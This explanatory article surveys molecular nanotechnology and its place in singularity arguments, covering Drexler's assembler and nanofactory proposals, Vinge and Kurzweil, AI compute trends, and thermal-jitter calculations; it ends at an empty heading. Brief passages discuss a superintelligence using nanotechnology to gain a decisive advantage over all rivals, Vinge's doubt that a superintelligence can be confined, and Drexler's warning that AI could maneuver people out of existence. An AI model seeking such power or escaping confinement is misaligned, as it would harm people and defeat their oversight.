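# Molecular nanotechnology in arguments about the singularity: is it possible, and does superintelligence need it?

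## What are molecular nanotechnology and the singularity?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building products with tiny machines. The machines would guide reactive molecules to chosen positions, where they would bond, so that the product's atoms end up where the design specifies. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out the proposal between 1981 and 1992. "Molecular manufacturing" and "atomically precise manufacturing" mean roughly the same thing. Nobody has built such a system. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy investigated in the mid-2010s, it found no scientific consensus on whether anyone could, even in principle.

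The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. The idea has a separate history from molecular nanotechnology, but many writers on the future have linked the two since the 1980s.

### Ordinary nanotechnology and Drexler's proposal

Most of what is now called "nanotechnology" has little to do with Drexler. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms, and the word usually covers almost any work at that scale, including fine particles, thin coatings, carbon nanotubes and the transistors on computer chips. The 2015 US federal budget gave more than $1.5 billion to this broad field, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort toward Drexler's goal. Chemists also use "molecular nanotechnology" more loosely than he does. For example, *A molecular assembler that produces polymers*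 (2020) applies the term to the general study of molecular hinges, rotors and switches.

Molecular nanotechnology would handle atoms individually, whereas a chip factory deposits and etches them in huge numbers. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler classes both chip-making and flint-knapping as "bulk technology". Some laboratory instruments already handle single atoms. The scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) uses a tiny electric current to image a surface atom by atom, and it can also move single atoms or make them react. Researchers at IBM used one to spell out the company's name in atoms. But an STM cannot follow a program to build objects of everyday size, as the proposal requires.

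Suppose a machine of the kind Drexler has in mind is working on a block of diamond covered in hydrogen atoms. It has to attach a small carbon fragment at one spot and leave the neighbouring spots alone. Stirring reagents into a flask would not work, because the hydrogens are chemically much alike and a drifting molecule may react with any of them. A mechanical arm could instead bring a tool to the chosen hydrogen. The tool's tip binds hydrogen more strongly than the surface does, so it pulls the atom off and leaves an open bond. A second tool then presses the carbon fragment onto that bond. The fragment now binds more tightly to the diamond than to the tool, so it stays behind when the arm draws back. The machine reloads its tools and repeats the cycle at the next site.

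Mechanosynthesis means making or breaking a chosen chemical bond by positioning the reacting molecules mechanically, without relying on random collisions. The reactions may be ordinary, but the machine controls where they happen. Drexler wrote in *Molecular engineering* (1981) that molecular machines can "select individual bonds on the basis of position alone". The arm that positions the molecules must be stiff enough that heat does not shake its tip to the wrong site, a fraction of a nanometre away, and the reaction at the tip must go as intended almost every time.

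Proponents of molecular nanotechnology prefer diamondoid because they need a stiff material. In this debate, "diamondoid" means any stiff solid with dense covalent bonds (strong bonds in which atoms share electrons), such as diamond. Chemists use the word more narrowly, for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons.

### Assemblers and nanofactories

An assembler is a hypothetical molecular machine that builds other structures, possibly including copies of itself, by mechanosynthesis. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of devices that copy themselves, compares an assembler to an industrial robot. In early descriptions, assemblers were free-moving and far too small to see.

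A section of *Engines of Creation* is headed "Universal Assemblers", which led some critics to think Drexler was promising a machine that could make any object. He rejects that reading in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), and points to a statement in the book that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". The misreading is understandable, because the chapter with that heading also describes assemblers building "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", which a hasty reader could take to mean anything at all.

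Later proposals replace the roaming assembler with a nanofactory, a larger, fixed system of many molecular machines that builds products under computer control. The version Drexler described to Open Philanthropy would be the size of a desktop appliance or bigger. It would take in simple molecules containing common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Small devices, each specialised for a particular material, would move the molecules and bond them into blocks, which larger devices would join into larger blocks. A data file would set the final shape, as in a 3D printer. This idea is less extravagant than the all-purpose assembler because no single device has to carry out every reaction.

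A nanofactory could also make the parts for another nanofactory. The important number is then the doubling time, which is how long a self-copying system takes to double in quantity. As long as materials and energy last, ten doublings multiply the starting stock about a thousandfold, and thirty multiply it about a billionfold. Much of the hope and fear around molecular nanotechnology comes from this exponential growth, and less from the precision of the products.

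### From Feynman's lecture to *Nanosystems*

Accounts of molecular nanotechnology usually begin with a lecture that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960). Most of the lecture concerns shrinking ordinary machinery. Feynman proposed that machinists build remote-controlled hands at a quarter of normal size. Those hands would make tools to their own scale, then more hands at a quarter of their own size. Each stage would produce more copies, until a billion tiny factories were drilling and stamping parts in parallel. Towards the end, Feynman asked whether people might eventually arrange atoms one by one, provided the arrangement was chemically stable. He knew of no physical principle against it, but joked that chemists would have learned to synthesise anything by the time physicists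 had their machines working.

Feynman's 1959 argument for miniaturisation already included computers. He thought that a computer with millions of times as many elements as those of his day could make judgments and recognise faces, but that it might have to be as large as the Pentagon if built from the components then available. This is why he was interested in wires 10 or 100 atoms across.

Drexler, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the opposite route in a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, starting with molecules and building upward. Living cells already use machinery with atomically exact parts, so he argued that engineers could design new proteins, have bacteria produce them, and let them assemble themselves into simple molecular machines. Those machines would then use tougher materials to build a second generation that could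 work without water and at extreme temperatures.

One obstacle was that chemists in 1981 could not predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler replied that an engineer does not have to. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10<sup>1300</sup> different sequences, and if only one in 10<sup>700</sup> folded predictably, some 10<sup>600</sup> usable designs would remain. Drexler assumed this fraction for the sake of argument, and having many usable designs does not make any of them easy to find. But the distinction between predicting how natural proteins fold and designing proteins to fold predictably is valid, and the rest of the paper depends on it.

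*Engines of Creation* introduced the proposal to the general public in 1986 and made "assembler" a familiar word among futurists. Besides manufacturing, it covered medicine, space travel, weapons and computers. Drexler estimated that a simple mechanical computer with parts a few atoms wide would fit into a hundredth of a cubic micron, and wrote that nanotechnology "can help mind emerge in machines". In the foreword, the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined intelligent machines with trillions of microscopic processors.

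*Nanosystems* followed in 1992. It is a technical treatise with chapters on positional error, energy loss, reaction chemistry and factory design. In it, Drexler uses a method he calls exploratory engineering, which applies known physics to show the minimum that future machines could do, before anyone can build them. In the 2015 conversation he said that *Engines of Creation* had tried to mark the outer boundary of the possible, while *Nanosystems* argued more conservatively for a smaller range of materials and products. Disputes about feasibility often go wrong because one side attacks *Engines of Creation* while the other defends *Nanosystems*.

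### Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and the singularity

A superintelligence is an AI that is far better than people, including large groups of experts, at almost all intellectual tasks. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described something close to this, which he called an "ultraintelligent machine". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could, and the better machine could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

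If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the loop slows down even as the machines get smarter. The argument also requires someone or something to carry out the new designs. A better program needs only a computer to run on, but a better chip has to be made in a factory. Good's brief account doesn't specify how much of the improvement would be in software and how much in hardware.

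The word "singularity" took its present meaning largely from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) builds on Good and cites an older remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress that kept getting faster, whereas Vinge meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which, he argued, progress would accelerate out of control and existing models of the future would stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

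By Vinge's definition, a singularity requires superintelligence but not nanotechnology. A world full of nanofactories but run by people of ordinary intelligence would not have had one. Vinge wrote that "superhumanity is the essence" and that without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches". Some later writers use the word more broadly for any great technological upheaval, including one caused by nanotechnology.

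Vinge also does not include nanotechnology among his routes to superhuman intelligence. He lists computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. The first three depend heavily on better computer hardware, which he expected because hardware had improved steadily over the preceding decades. He cites Drexler for insight into how far technology might go, but disagrees that people could safely confine a superintelligence and still use its results, as Drexler thought, because he considered confinement impractical.

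Vinge also described a future in which hardware becomes extremely powerful but no superhuman intelligence emerges, because people never manage to automate the harder parts of design. Powerful hardware is therefore not sufficient for his singularity. It might still be necessary, and if ordinary chips stopped improving too early, molecular nanotechnology could be necessary too.

### Requirement, accelerator or instrument

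Nanotechnology has three roles in arguments about the singularity: a requirement for superintelligence, a way to speed its development, and a tool it could use to exercise power. Writers often shift between these roles without distinguishing them, although the same discovery could affect each argument very differently. For example, a proof that assemblers cannot work would rule out superintelligence if it requires them, but would only remove one possible tool if a superintelligence would merely find them useful.

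If superintelligence requires nanotechnology, then only molecular-scale manufacturing could supply enough computing power for it. The relevant evidence concerns how much computation intelligence takes and how much conventional chips can ultimately provide. A single superintelligence running on conventional chips would refute the claim that nanotechnology is required.

A weaker claim is that nanotechnology is an accelerator, meaning that superintelligence is possible without it but would come sooner with it. The vastly cheaper computers that nanotechnology might make possible would help a great deal if computing power is the bottleneck, but much less if AI is limited by a lack of good algorithms, data or experimental results. Nanotechnology that arrives after the first superintelligence cannot have hastened it, though it could still speed up later rounds of improvement.

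In arguments that treat molecular nanotechnology as an instrument of power, a superintelligence already exists, on whatever hardware, and develops the technology for its own ends. This might give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. People have failed to build an assembler for four decades, but this is weaker evidence against such arguments than against a claim that human engineers will soon build one, because the arguments assume a much better engineer. They still need evidence that physics and chemistry permit the machines, that even a brilliant designer could get through the necessary experiments and toolmaking quickly, and that nanotechnology would add much to the superintelligence's other means of power.

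## Why did futurists tie superintelligence to nanotechnology?

In the 1980s, nobody knew how to write a program as intelligent as a person, and computers were far too weak to run one. Molecular nanotechnology seemed to offer a way around both problems. Tiny machines could record how the brain works, so that engineers could copy intelligence without first understanding it, and molecular factories could build computers powerful enough to run the copy.

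### Copying the brain

Drexler was more confident about assemblers than about AI. In *Engines of Creation*, he treats the assembler as an engineering problem, but says that a genuinely intelligent program would require new science and is therefore "beyond firm projection". He therefore proposed copying the brain, a route to AI that needed no theory of intelligence. Virus-sized machines would study the brain cell by cell, and molecule by molecule where necessary. Once engineers knew how neurons behave, they could build faster artificial ones and connect them in the same pattern.

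The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), described the scan in more detail. Billions of nanobots (robots the size of a blood cell or smaller) would travel through the brain's capillaries, record the neurons around them and send out the data wirelessly. The main obstacle he discusses is the blood-brain barrier, the tightly packed capillary lining that keeps most substances out of the brain. Only a nanobot about 20 nanometres across or smaller could slip through, and it would be too small to carry much equipment. In one of his alternatives, the nanobot stays in the capillary and pushes a thin arm through the lining. The arm would have to reach only about 50 microns, because almost every neuron lies close to a capillary. But it would have to be less than 20 nanometres wide, which makes it more than about 2,500 times as long as it is wide.

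Even with a perfect scanner, someone copying a brain would need to know which of its features matter. Drexler thought neurons were simple enough for engineers to imitate. Kurzweil, however, quotes the computational neuroscientist Anthony Bell, who lists several processes inside and between neurons that change how they fire, and concludes that the neuron is not a separate level of computation. If Bell is right, a wiring diagram would not be enough. Kurzweil answers that a whole region can be easier to model than one of its cells, just as a physiologist can describe how the pancreas regulates insulin without simulating every molecule in an islet cell. That may well be true of many brain regions, but nobody can know in advance that it is true of all of them.

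Kurzweil says researchers can learn the brain's principles by sampling just enough connections in each region to see the pattern. They would need to scan much more to "upload" a particular person, meaning to move that person's mind into a computer. Marvin Minsky (1995) was interested in uploading. In *Virtual Molecular Reality*, he looks forward to a time when doctors routinely send nanoprobes into the brain, download its knowledge and load it into a "more capacious and reliable" one. He connects this with Vinge's singularity, but he is writing about improving people and does not argue that AI must wait for that.

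None of this makes nanobots necessary for AI, even for AI copied from the brain. Kurzweil's own book describes a scanner at Texas A&M University that could slice and image a whole mouse brain in a month, at a resolution of 250 nanometres. Slicing destroys the brain, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to survive the procedure but matters very little for research into how brains work. Nanobots would have shown finer detail and the living brain in action, which could at most have sped up AI research.

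AI researchers made their recent advances without a detailed brain scan. Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), attributes these advances to neural networks with many layers, which are programs that only roughly resemble the brain and learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. Kurzweil recalls visiting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964, when Rosenblatt had a one-layer network that could recognise printed letters but failed if the size or font changed. Rosenblatt already suspected that more layers would solve the problem. According to Kurzweil, computers did not become cheap enough to make this work until the mid-2010s. On this account, AI was held back by a lack of computing power, so the argument that nanotechnology is needed for hardware is more serious than the argument that it is needed for brain scans.

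### Computers built by molecular machines

Drexler estimated how fast an artificial brain might run by comparing electronic parts with their counterparts in a living brain. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches in the 1980s were already a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. He used the smaller ratio and concluded that a brainlike electronic device would think about a million times faster than a person.

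He then imagined a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels. If it ran a million times faster than a brain and gave off a million times more heat, it would need 15 megawatts of electricity, and three tons of boiling-hot water would pour out of it every minute. Every ten seconds it would do as much design work as a human engineer does in a year. The arithmetic is right, since ten seconds at that speed equals ten million seconds of human work, which is about 2,800 hours, or roughly a year of eight-hour days.

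Drexler calls the estimate crude. The factor of a million comes from comparing neurons with ordinary electronics, so it depends less on nanotechnology than it appears to. In Drexler's design, molecular machinery makes the device compact and also lets it learn, because tiny computers and assemblers around every artificial synapse rebuild the connection in response to experience. Today's neural networks do not need this machinery to learn, because they store connection strengths as numbers in memory that a program can change.

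Kurzweil put more weight on energy. He expects the next paradigm for computers to be three-dimensional molecular computing, combined with reversible computing, in which a circuit recovers most of the energy it uses instead of losing it as heat. He estimates that reversible logic could cut energy needs by as much as a billionfold, and that parts ten times smaller in every dimension would cut them by another factor of a thousand. Together these would reduce the energy for each operation about a trillionfold. If anything close to this is achievable, computing could eventually grow much further, but the estimate doesn't establish how much computing a superintelligence needs.

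Meanwhile, ordinary chips kept improving. Kurzweil calculates that, after adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his 2024 book as in 2005. Developers also bought far more chips. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computation used to train the most notable AI models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. The largest systems contained more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. These systems are much bulkier than Drexler's sapphire mug, but an artificial mind does not have to be as small as a mug or a human brain.

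The industry behind this growth already existed for other reasons. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT's release in 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Graphics and neural networks both require huge numbers of simple calculations, so developers could use the same kind of chip for AI, and the factories could switch to new designs quickly. Drexler and Kurzweil focused on how much a single computer could improve, and gave less attention to how much intelligence could come from warehouses full of moderately good ones.

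Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that data centres held about 20 million AI chips by August 2026, and that an AI had recently solved a mathematical problem that experts had failed to solve for 80 years. Conventional factories made all of these chips, so AI did not need molecular nanotechnology to reach its 2026 level.

Current AI is not a superintelligence, so superintelligence could still require nanotechnology even if very capable AI does not. Conventional chips might stop improving, or become too expensive, before anyone can build something far beyond human experts. Neither Drexler's comparison of switches nor Kurzweil's energy estimates shows that chips from conventional factories would be inadequate. The success of larger machines so far is some evidence against the idea, but the trend may not continue.

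### Kurzweil's changing order of events

In a 2005 book, Kurzweil described overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, using "robotics" to include human-level AI. He considered robotics the most important because he thought a sufficiently advanced intelligence could overcome any obstacle, but he expected nanotechnology to come slightly earlier. According to *The slow road to digital matter*, an essay on the book's twentieth anniversary, he had forecast full molecular nanotechnology for around 2025 and superhuman AI for 2029.

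*The Singularity is Nearer* keeps the 2029 date for AI that can pass for human in conversation, but now puts AI before nanotechnology. AI comes from cheaper computing and better neural networks, and nanotechnology matures in the 2030s, when it is used to connect the upper layers of people's brains to computers in the cloud. Kurzweil expects this to extend human minds millions of times over by 2045, and he calls this merger the singularity.

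Kurzweil's definition of the singularity nearly requires nanotechnology, because his singularity is a change in people. Vinge's definition does not, so two people who agree about every future event can still disagree about whether "the singularity" needs nanotechnology.

Kurzweil's merger also may not need Drexler's kind of machinery. *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*, Kathleen Miles's report on a talk at Singularity University, describes his nanobots as tiny robots made from DNA strands. DNA is a soft molecule that works in water, so a robot made from it would have little in common with a diamondoid machine. A surgically implanted device might also achieve part of the merger without nanobots.

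### The loop in *Engines of Creation*

Drexler himself expected AI and nanotechnology to speed each other up, and his argument did not put either one first. He distinguished "social AI", which deals with human minds and might hold a conversation, from "technical AI", which deals with the physical world and might design machines. Technical AI was the kind that mattered for his argument, and he thought it could be easier to build because it would not have to imitate people.

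Drexler's main evidence was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that worked by rules of thumb and could invent new ones. Lenat gave it the rulebook of a naval war game and a simulator, and let it design fleets overnight. In the morning he discarded the bad designs and guided the program. Other players laughed at the resulting fleet because it looked so strange, but it won the 1981 national tournament, and another EURISKO fleet won in 1982 under different rules. Lenat gave the program about 40 percent of the credit. Drexler reasoned that similar programs, given software that simulates molecules, would one day design molecular machines.

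In Drexler's account, design software helps engineers build the first assembler sooner and prepare many further designs before it arrives. Assemblers then build computers for AI that thinks a million times faster than people. This AI designs new equipment in seconds, and assemblers build it within minutes, so a million experiments can run at once. Technology advances rapidly until, in many fields, it reaches the limits set by natural law and stops at what Drexler calls a "lofty plateau".

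In this account, neither technology requires the other. Human engineers could build the first assembler with only modest help from software, and programmers could build AI on ordinary computers. Once both exist, the loop speeds up progress in each. A delay to one technology therefore removes the extra speed without necessarily stopping the other, which is roughly what has happened.

The design half of Drexler's loop arrived early. About two decades after the first conference of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes molecular nanotechnology, a writer for the institute observed that Drexler's prediction about design software had come true so completely that people took it for granted. In the 1990s, this writer had built a program that designed a microprocessor from a description of the instructions it should carry out. Assemblers never arrived, so conventional factories build the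 designs instead, which makes the loop slower but keeps the same feedback. Kurzweil describes this feedback as a general law, under which each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design.

One objection is that AI may not become good enough to close Drexler's loop on the hardware available to it. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an online essay arguing that molecular nanotechnology is feasible, describes how this could happen. An AI better than human researchers starts improving its own software and gets smarter without any new chips, but the easy improvements run out before it can design nanotechnology, or engineered organisms that could do a similar job. It must then wait for conventional industry to build much more computing power, which could take many years.

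The commenter doesn't estimate where software improvement would stop, and nobody has a reliable estimate. But the possibility matters because people who predict a sudden leap often assume that the first superhuman AI can design anything physics allows. Being better than people at AI research doesn't guarantee that ability. The objection still doesn't make nanotechnology a requirement for superintelligence, because the stalled AI needs more computing power, and ordinary factories can supply that, if slowly. The AI would be permanently stuck only if those factories reached their own limit before supplying enough, and neither it nor its human colleagues could find a better way to make computers.

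### Which should come first?

If AI and nanotechnology can arrive separately, their order may matter for safety. The Foresight Institute writer called this a "perennial question" at the institute's meetings and guessed that AI would come about a decade before nanotechnology.

The argument for developing safe AI before nanotechnology starts from the risk of war. A country with nanofactories might mass-produce new weapons before anyone had agreed how to control them. A 2005 article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) warned that an unprepared world could end up with "nano-anarchy" or "nano-tyranny". The Foresight writer feared a world with "nano-weapons but no nanofactories", and compared dangerous inventions to loaded guns in the hands of children. In this comparison, most inventions add another gun, but a well-made AI could be more like an adult who can look after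 the children.

Kurzweil similarly suggests that nanotechnology can defend people against engineered viruses, and that advanced AI can defend them against self-copying nanomachines. He then asks what will defend them against a hostile intelligence greater than their own. The main weakness of the case for developing AI first is that an AI can protect people only if its makers have made it safe, and a race to finish before nanotechnology arrives leaves them less time to do so. Drexler had already warned that advanced AI systems "could maneuver people out of existence".

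The IEET article did not recommend an order. It reported that Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, expected a singularity within ten years. It did not judge whether he was right, but urged governments to plan for molecular manufacturing in any case. That was sensible advice given how little anyone knew about the timing, although the article's forecast for molecular manufacturing was also ten years.

The argument for building superintelligence before nanotechnology conflicts with the claim that superintelligence needs molecular computers, because nanotechnology would have to come first to make those computers. The argument also depends on nanotechnology being close. As long as no country is near building a nanofactory, the danger of a war fought with nanotechnology gives little reason to hurry AI.

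### How much could nanotechnology speed things up?

Numbers make the accelerator claim easier to assess. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in October 2026, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would double twenty times in 15 years, reaching about a million times its present level.

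That calculation assumes the current rate will continue, which it may not. Growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold a year, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. A shortage of money could also slow growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page showed five of the largest technology companies on course to spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations bring in. The total stock of AI chips has grown faster than quarterly sales, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 by Epoch AI's count, but it cannot do so indefinitely, because it grows only through sales.

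A manufacturing system that copies itself could grow much faster. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* cites an estimate that robot factories could double in about five weeks, and a commenter there points out that animals can double in one to three days using little more than air and feed. Some calculations for molecular machinery give doubling times as short as about an hour.

| What grows | Doubling time | Time to grow a millionfold |
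|---|---|---|
| AI computing power sold per quarter | 9 months | 15 years |
| Self-copying robot factories | 5 weeks | just under 2 years |
| Animals, as a model for future machinery | 1 to 3 days | 20 to 60 days |

There are reasons to be cautious about the shorter times. Animals show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but no animal makes computer chips. The figure for robot factories is disputed. Another commenter on the same essay guesses that a machine shop would take about five years to reproduce its own contents, even leaving out the electronics and other parts it could not make. At that rate, a millionfold increase would take a century, and the existing chip industry would easily outpace it. The chip industry also has a head start, with millions of chips already in use, whereas one kilogram of machinery needs twenty doublings to reach about a thousand tonnes.

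Even if someone built computer factories that doubled every three days, energy and heat would soon limit their growth. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports, citing Stanford University's AI Index, that AI data centres were drawing about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025. A million times as much computing at the same efficiency would need about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts, roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Kurzweil cites the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas, who estimated that people could release only about 10<sup>15</sup> watts without upsetting the planet's heat balance. At present efficiency, AI would pass Freitas's limit after about 15 doublings, or 45 days.

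More efficient computers would raise that limit. A thousandfold improvement in efficiency would cut the power needed for a millionfold increase to about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. That is still about twice Kurzweil's figure for world power use in 2005, but well within Freitas's limit. Better nanotechnology might provide this improvement, as Kurzweil's figures for reversible computing suggest. However, copying an existing computer does not make it more efficient. A person or an AI must design and test a better one, and faster factories do not automatically speed up that work.

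Design could therefore limit how fast AI improves. Suppose each new generation of AI takes 18 months, with nine months for making the computers and nine for designing chips, writing software and running experiments. If nanofactories cut the manufacturing time to nothing, each generation would still take nine months, so progress would only double in speed. To go much faster, the AI would also have to shorten the other nine months. It might do so through better software alone, without any nanotechnology, or by running its experiments on more computers, which nanofactories could also make faster.

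## What do Drexler's calculations show?

The claim that molecular machinery could double in about an hour goes back to Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*. The book grew out of his 1991 MIT doctoral dissertation, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, which Minsky supervised. The book's figures come from exploratory engineering, so they are no more reliable than that method.

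### Exploratory engineering

Drexler describes the method as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law", in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler* on the blog Overcoming Bias. His model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out how rockets could leave the Earth decades before anyone built one that did. Most people dismissed rocket flight in the early 1900s, but *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that physicists already knew Newton's laws and how much energy chemical fuels release.

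An exploratory engineer picks a design simple enough to analyse and assumes unfavourable values for any uncertain quantities. If the design still works on paper, future machines should be able to do at least as well. One workable design is therefore enough to set a lower bound on what is possible. An upper bound is much harder to establish, because it has to cover every design anyone might think of.

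Some of Drexler's assumptions do seem to have been cautious. He sketched a robot arm containing millions of atoms, and a later designer drew a similar device with only 2,596, according to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, though the smaller arm is also only a drawing. The article is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

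The method's weakness is that a safety margin covers only the effects the designer has thought of. If an engineer allows for ten times the expected friction, the machine will survive friction five times worse than expected, but the allowance doesn't help if two parts unexpectedly react and fuse. Ordinary engineers discover such problems by building prototypes, which an exploratory engineer can't do. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay in defence of such work, concedes that many people hold it in low regard. This weakness may be one reason.

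The comparison with rockets also suffers from selection bias, since people remember Tsiolkovsky because rockets worked. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024) mentions Tsiolkovsky and Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, as people whose theories came decades before working machines. But its author still becomes more sceptical of Drexler's proposal because experimenters have made so little progress since 1992.

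Open Philanthropy lists the capabilities that Drexler derived in the book. These are some of the most important:

| Capability | Drexler's estimate |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in positioning reactive molecules | about 0.1 nanometres |
| Reactions carried out by one device | more than a million per second |
| Time to make a one-kilogram object | less than 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) |
| Time for a production system to double | less than 10,000 seconds |
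| Computing per watt | 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second |
| Heat removed from a cubic centimetre by coolant | about 100,000 watts |

### Why small machines would be fast

The speed comes from scaling laws, which describe how a machine's properties change with its size. Suppose an engineer shrinks a robot arm to a tenth of its length, width and thickness, using the same material. Its stiffness (the force needed to bend it by a given distance) falls to a tenth, but its mass falls to a thousandth. The arm's natural frequency is proportional to the square root of stiffness divided by mass, so it rises tenfold. By this rule, if an arm one metre long can make one movement per second, an arm 100 nanometres long can make ten million per second.

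Drexler's figure of a million reactions per second is well below that. For repetitive work he proposed a "molecular mill", which would be faster than an arm and would use belts and rollers to carry molecules past each other. In his 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he gave the example of parts spaced one nanometre apart on a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres per second, which is slower than walking pace. At that speed, 100 million parts would pass a device beside the conveyor every second.

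Even at these speeds, one device would take far too long to make anything large. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, calculated that a machine placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to make a gram of product. To make a kilogram of diamond in an hour, a factory would need about 14 million billion such machines. If each were an arm of four million carbon atoms, together they would weigh only about a gram. A one-kilogram factory would therefore have plenty of mass left for equipment to supply the arms, remove heat and put the pieces together.

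According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler's factory would put the pieces together in about ten stages. The later stages use larger arms, which move more slowly but carry much more. An arm ten times longer makes a tenth as many movements in the same time, but can handle blocks with a thousand times the mass.

Shrinking a machine also makes friction and sticking bigger problems, because a machine a tenth of the size has ten times as much surface for its volume. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains that oil would not help at this scale, because a molecule of lubricant would behave more like a piece of grit. Feynman had already suggested in 1959 that tiny bearings could run dry, and Drexler analysed how to shape two surfaces so that their atoms slide past each other without locking together.

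### Can a molecular arm hold still?

Heat keeps atoms in constant motion, and the chemist Martin Moskovits objected that this motion would make a molecular robot's limbs jitter too much to place atoms accurately. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who has worked on nanotechnology with Drexler and Freitas, answered in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology debate round 1 to Merkle over Moskovits* that Drexler had already calculated the jitter.

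The simplest version of the calculation treats the tip of the arm as a weight on a spring. At temperature *T*, heat gives the spring an average energy of ½*kT*, where *k* is a constant of nature called Boltzmann's constant. A spring of stiffness *s*, stretched by a distance *x*, stores an energy of ½*sx*². Setting the two equal gives the typical displacement of the tip:

*x* = √(*kT* / *s*)

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, *kT* is about 4.1 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is about 0.15 nanometres long, so the tip must usually stay well within that distance of its target. The table gives the typical displacement for three stiffnesses, and the chance that at any given moment the tip is off by at least a full bond length in either direction along a given line.

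| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement | Chance of being off by a bond length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 nanometres | nearly half |
| 1 | 0.06 nanometres | about 2 percent |
| 10 | 0.02 nanometres | about 1 in 6 trillion |

Making the arm a hundred times stiffer cuts the jitter only tenfold, but it makes large misses extremely rare. Cooling helps less, since even at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the jitter is half its room-temperature value.

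This is why the proposal relies on stiff materials. A solid diamond bar 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres wide, fixed at one end, has a stiffness of about 200 newtons per metre at the other, so its tip would jitter by only 0.004 nanometres. A plastic bar of the same shape might be a thousand times less stiff, so its tip would jitter by about the length of a chemical bond. Drexler accepts this limit for soft machines, and told Open Philanthropy that a device made from biological molecules might place building blocks to within a nanometre but could not position small molecules accurately.

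Quantum mechanics also makes the tip's position uncertain, but at room temperature thermal vibration matters far more, according to the online encyclopedia AccessScience. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* stresses that every component between the tool tip and the object it is working on has to be stiff, not just the arm. If an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre works on an object whose mounting has a stiffness of only 0.1, the jitter between them will still be about 0.2 nanometres. Technical critics of *Nanosystems* similarly complain that Drexler mostly analysed components separately and that a whole machine would wobble more.

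The wobble is an engineering problem, and the calculation gives no reason to think it can't be solved. Existing instruments also show that thermal noise doesn't make atomic precision impossible. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, notes that scanning tunnelling microscopes (STMs) routinely detect displacements of a hundredth of a nanometre. But STMs are large and slow, and Drexler's arms would have to be just as accurate while moving a million times a second.

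Accuracy matters because errors add up. If an arm made of four million atoms copied itself and put one atom in a million in the wrong place, the copy would contain about four errors on average, and only about 2 percent of copies would be perfect. Drexler estimated that a suitable reaction could go wrong as rarely as once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts. At that rate almost every arm would be perfect, but a kilogram of diamond would still contain about 50 billion errors, so large products would need spare parts and designs that tolerate defects. The thermal calculation covers only errors caused by a tool being in the wrong place. A tool in the right place can still cause the wrong reaction, and much of the criticism from chemists concerns that possibility.

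### Computers made of sliding rods

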